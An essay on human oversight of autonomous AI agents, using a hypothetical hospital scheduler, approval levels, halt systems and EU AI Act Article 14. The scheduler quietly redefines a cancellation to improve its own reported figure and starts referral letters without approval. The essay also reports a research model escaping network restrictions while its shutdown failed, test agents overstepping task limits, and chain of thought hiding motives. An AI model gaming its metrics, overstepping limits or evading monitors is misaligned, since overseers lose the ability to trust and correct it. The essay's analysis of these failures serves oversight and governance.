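Tests before release don't always reveal which limits an agent needs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods on hard, open-ended problems. Its persistence also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. During limited internal use, staff saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A hospital should expect to revise its limits after the first months of real work.

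### Approving a goal and approving an action

An agent's request to send a letter needs a different kind of answer, from a different person, than its request to start working on referrals. The manager can answer the first in seconds, but the second requires a short document that states the purpose, the formula for measuring success, the source of the data, the people affected and an end date. Under a rule that changing any line cancels the approval, the agent would have needed new permission in February to stop counting patients who quickly got a new date, even though the stated purpose was still "fewer cancellations". A separate program should calculate the monthly figure from the approved formula, so that the agent can't change the measure by changing its report.

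Current schemes for dividing work with agents seldom separate these two kinds of approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. It treats the level as the designer's choice, separate from the agent's capability.

| User's role | How the work is divided | The hospital scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action | The manager tells it which operation to move |
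| Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any point | The manager and the agent edit one timetable |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | It asks which surgeons can share a theatre |
| Approver | The agent asks only in specified risky cases, or when it fails | It asks before moving an urgent case |
| Observer | The user can watch and use an emergency off switch | The manager reads the log |

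*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these roles for agents that organisations build for themselves, and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. But organisations need to check which scheme a supplier is using. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews a different scale, in which the *AI* is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it. A contract for "consultant-level autonomy" could therefore describe an agent that waits for instructions or one that takes the lead.

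The hospital could rate the choice of goals separately, as with the older levels of automation. The manager could then be an observer for routine timetables and an operator for goals.

People should pay closer attention when approving goals than when approving actions, because they get far fewer requests. Claude Code users rejected plans much more often than permission prompts, which is some evidence for this. But Feng and colleagues list disengaged users and meaningless approvals as an unsolved problem of the approver's role, and goal approval fails if the agent changes its goal without submitting the change.

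### Duties to stop and ask

The hospital can make the agent responsible for raising questions. Ordinary software can detect some of the conditions for asking, such as a message to a new type of recipient or an edit to a stored formula. Other conditions depend on the agent's judgement, as in "ask if you are unsure whether the hospital would want this".

The off-switch game suggests that an agent that is sure of its goal might not follow a rule that relies on its own judgement. An event rule, such as one about new types of recipient, would stop the first referral letter however confident the agent was. The hospital can't write an event rule for everything, so it needs both kinds, but it should rely on the agent's judgement only where failing to ask would do little harm.

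Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, doesn't always reflect its real motives. Supervisors therefore can't always rely on it to check the agent's judgement. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

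### The power to halt

People can halt an agent without understanding its goal, which is a great advantage. In 2026 OpenAI had to find out whether its own halt worked.

In August, after an earlier incident, the company introduced a rule for its training runs and tests. According to Fortune, automated monitors would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff would have to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September, a research model got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and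 a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

Monitoring and staff had both been faster than the August rule required. The failure came at the last step, which on paper was the easiest. The time an agent keeps running after something goes wrong is

$$T = t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{stop}},$$

and in September this was about $15 + 3 + 150 = 168$ minutes. At the hospital scheduler's rate of 600 actions an hour, that would be 1,680 actions.

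OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that the company has since built. The system connects all the computing jobs in which the company's research models produce output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the halt system goes down, the output stops too. This is a sensible design, because an outage then interrupts jobs instead of leaving them running unchecked.

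If someone had ordered a halt as soon as the September alert was acknowledged, and the new system had worked as described, the run would have lasted less than 19 minutes, or about 186 actions at the hospital's rate. Only six of those actions would have come after the order. A faster switch would now help very little, because people spend almost all the remaining time noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

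This also limits what a halt can do about self-set goals. The September model was still working on a question people had given it, and a monitor could detect the problem because the model broke a clear rule about the network. The scheduler's new definition of a cancellation broke no such rule. If nobody is alerted, $t_{\text{alert}}$ could be months, and a 35-second switch would make no difference.

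Stopping the agent can't recall letters that have already gone out, and in a hospital it can also do harm. If the agent stops at ten in the morning with forty patients in the building, the staff need the last approved timetable in a form they can use without the agent. The hospital should rehearse this, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when it was needed.

Stopping work is normal even for organisations that specialise in testing. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber-security tests after agents went beyond the limits of their task and took sustained action against real people. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute reports that it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests.

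OpenAI also added checks before a model runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that making one as rigorous for AI will be hard. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, a model also needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These reviews happen at fixed points, so they would miss a goal that an agent adopts between them.

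### Sharing oversight among builder, deployer and user

No single person at the hospital could operate all these arrangements. The vendor, the IT department and the manager can each supply only some of the four conditions of oversight.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a similar division for cyber-security. Governments would require developers, the companies that host models, the organisations that deploy them and the people who use them to secure whatever each controls. The principle is reasonable, though a developer has an obvious interest in spreading these duties. However, when an agent sets itself a new goal, none of these parties may notice. The vendor sees the agent using its email tool normally, the IT department sees permitted traffic, and the manager sees a good report. The hospital therefore needs to make one person responsible for asking what new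 work the agent has begun.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also divides the duties. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including human oversight under Article 14. In the Act's terms, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

| Clause | What it requires | What it could mean for the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | A screen that shows the agent's current work |
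| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Attention to delayed urgent surgery before minor inconveniences |
| 14(3) | Measures fit the risk, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in, specifies them for the deployer, or both | The vendor supplies the log and the hospital checks it |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance | Training that covers unassigned work |
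| 14(4)(b) | They stay aware of automation bias | A warning against trusting a report because it keeps improving |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | The definition of "failure" printed beside the figure |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | A way to restore yesterday's timetable |
| 14(4)(e) | They can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state | A timetable that works without the agent |
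| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two competent people confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions | Not applicable |

Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Without this requirement, a hospital could buy a system that is easy to oversee and give the job to someone with no time to do it.

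None of this is binding yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the duties the European Commission proposed to postpone, and the postponement has since become law. Duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the date as August 2028.

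### When the purpose changes after deployment

Article 14 covers a high-risk system for as long as it is in use, even if its goal changes. The clause on anomalies and unexpected performance fits the referral letters well. But the article was written for systems with a known purpose, which leaves three gaps.

"Intended purpose" in the Act means the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. These stay the same when an agent adopts a new goal. Under the Act's introductory text, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. "Foreseeable misuse" covers departures from the intended purpose that result from human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A goal the agent produced alone may therefore count as neither intended use nor misuse under Article 14(2).

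A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition doesn't require a person to make the change. A regulator could argue that the redefined cancellation qualifies, because the manager could no longer interpret the report correctly. However, the Act exempts changes in a learning system that the provider determined and documented in advance. A vendor might try to use this exemption by writing that the agent "may refine its performance measures", and regulators would have to decide whether such a vague sentence counts as determining the change in advance.

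The Act is weakest on systems that start outside the high-risk category. Its list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, and systems for emergency triage. Software that schedules patients who have already been accepted is probably not on it. If the agent began to influence who gets surgery at all, it might move into the category by itself. The Act makes a deployer responsible as a provider if the deployer itself changes the purpose in this way, but here the hospital changed nothing. The hospital's position would be much worse if it discovered the new work and let it continue, because it would then seem to have adopted the new purpose. No court has had to settle any of this, because the duties don't apply yet.

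### Meaningful human control

A system can have a stop button and require a person's signature without anyone really being in control of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, written for a debate about autonomous weapons, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for control. They drew on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their own actions. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts. The *tracing* condition requires its actions to lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

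Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A scheduler can run all night and stay under meaningful control if it would act differently whenever the hospital had good reason for it to. Approving every action doesn't give a person meaningful control if they don't understand what they are approving.

The referral letters pass the tracking test if the agent would have stopped writing them had the clinics been full. Its new goal would then still have responded to the hospital's reasons, even though nobody assigned it. The new definition of a cancellation fails the test because the agent went on improving its figure while more patients went home without surgery. Both cases fail the tracing test because the manager named on the file did not know about the letters or the new definition.

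This account is more precise than a general demand for a "human in the loop", and it allows some self-set goals while ruling out others. But it is much harder to use as a test. The surgeons, patients and finance director may have conflicting reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions don't determine whose should prevail. Tracking also concerns what a system *would* do in other circumstances. The hospital could check this by running a copy of the agent on invented data showing full clinics or a shortage of beds, and seeing whether it drops the project. The result would be less reliable if the agent recognised the test.

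### A government call for permanent control

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. His main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Britain will pursue the agreement when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should be a force for good and stay out of the wrong hands.

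*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the exchange, in which Burnham quotes a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but remained "highly uncertain". The call therefore rests on a warning about a possible future. Burnham also suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which would give them access to evidence that companies now withhold from the public.

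The first guardrail is incomplete as a rule for a system that sets its own goals. "What we want" is clear enough for cancellations, but the hospital had no view on referrals until the agent took them up. The second half of the guardrail is more useful, because an inspector could ask the hospital to show how it would notice a new project and how quickly it could stop one. "Always" could be read as requiring people to approve every action, which is unworkable when the scheduler takes 600 an hour. It could also mean that people can always find out what an agent is pursuing and end it, which is demanding but possible.

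### Whether to build fully autonomous AI at all

Some researchers would rule out fully autonomous AI systems instead of trying to supervise them. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent agent products and research and weighed the benefits and risks against a range of human values. They conclude that risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

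Adewumi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. Henry Peng Zou and colleagues (2025) make a milder proposal in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*. They want developers to build systems in which people and agents work together before pursuing full autonomy, and to judge progress by how well the two cooperate. Someone could accept this order of development without supporting a permanent ban.

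The case for human control is strongest for self-set goals, which may have no agreed standard for failure. But the claim that risk rises as people give up control is too general. In Anthropic's experiment, developers approved most of the dangerous commands that an automated reviewer blocked, so letting the reviewer make that decision made the work safer. The better argument is that people should keep deciding what is worth doing, even where machines are better at checking how it is done.

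One reply is that a ban would sacrifice real benefits. The referral letters might have brought frail patients to surgery in time, and no one at the hospital had thought of sending them. Semi-autonomous systems could preserve much of this benefit by proposing projects and waiting for approval. Some of it would be lost when a project is urgent, or when the agent has more good ideas than people have time to read. If an agent proposes forty projects a month and the hospital can properly consider ten, thirty go unexamined, and these may include some of the best. A hospital can tolerate this loss because it couldn't staff forty new projects anyway. The loss would be greater in research, where an agent might carry out most of the projects itself.

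Another reply is that rivals will build what a cautious company refuses to build. Events in 2026 partly support this. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some work in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, and neither company stopped development. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the August measures require about a fifth more computing power. Yet OpenAI did suspend its most advanced training for eleven days in September while competitors carried on, so a company can manage a short pause alone. Competition is a good reason not to rely on one company's restraint for years, but a poor argument against a rule that binds all of them. OpenAI itself calls for collective action and government intervention to control the pace of development.

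The objection that a ban would be unenforceable is harder to answer, because supporters of a ban don't agree on what it should cover. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond preset constraints. The hospital's scheduler writes letters, not code, so it would be legal. Adewumi and colleagues' definition depends on oversight, so the same scheduler might be legal in one hospital and illegal in another. *Defining AI Agents* cites the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But Feng and colleagues' observer level, which other researchers equate with full autonomy, already includes research systems such as the AI Scientist. Depending on the definition, a ban would affect nothing today or make existing software illegal.

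Goals are also hard to inspect. An owner who wants a self-directed agent could instruct it to "improve care" and truthfully say that a person had assigned its goal. Regulators do ban things they can't easily see, such as price-fixing, and deter companies through records, whistleblowers and large penalties. These methods could work against vendors who advertise self-directed agents, but much less well against goals that nobody intended.

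A law could instead prohibit the conditions that make self-set goals dangerous, by requiring every deployed agent to have an approved statement of its goal and measure, stored where the agent can't change it, and a way to halt it that works without its cooperation. An inspector could test the halt in an afternoon, and compare a month of the agent's actions with the approved statement. At the hospital, this comparison would reveal the referral letters immediately. The changed definition of a cancellation would take longer to find, because the inspector would have to recalculate the monthly figure from the theatre's own register.
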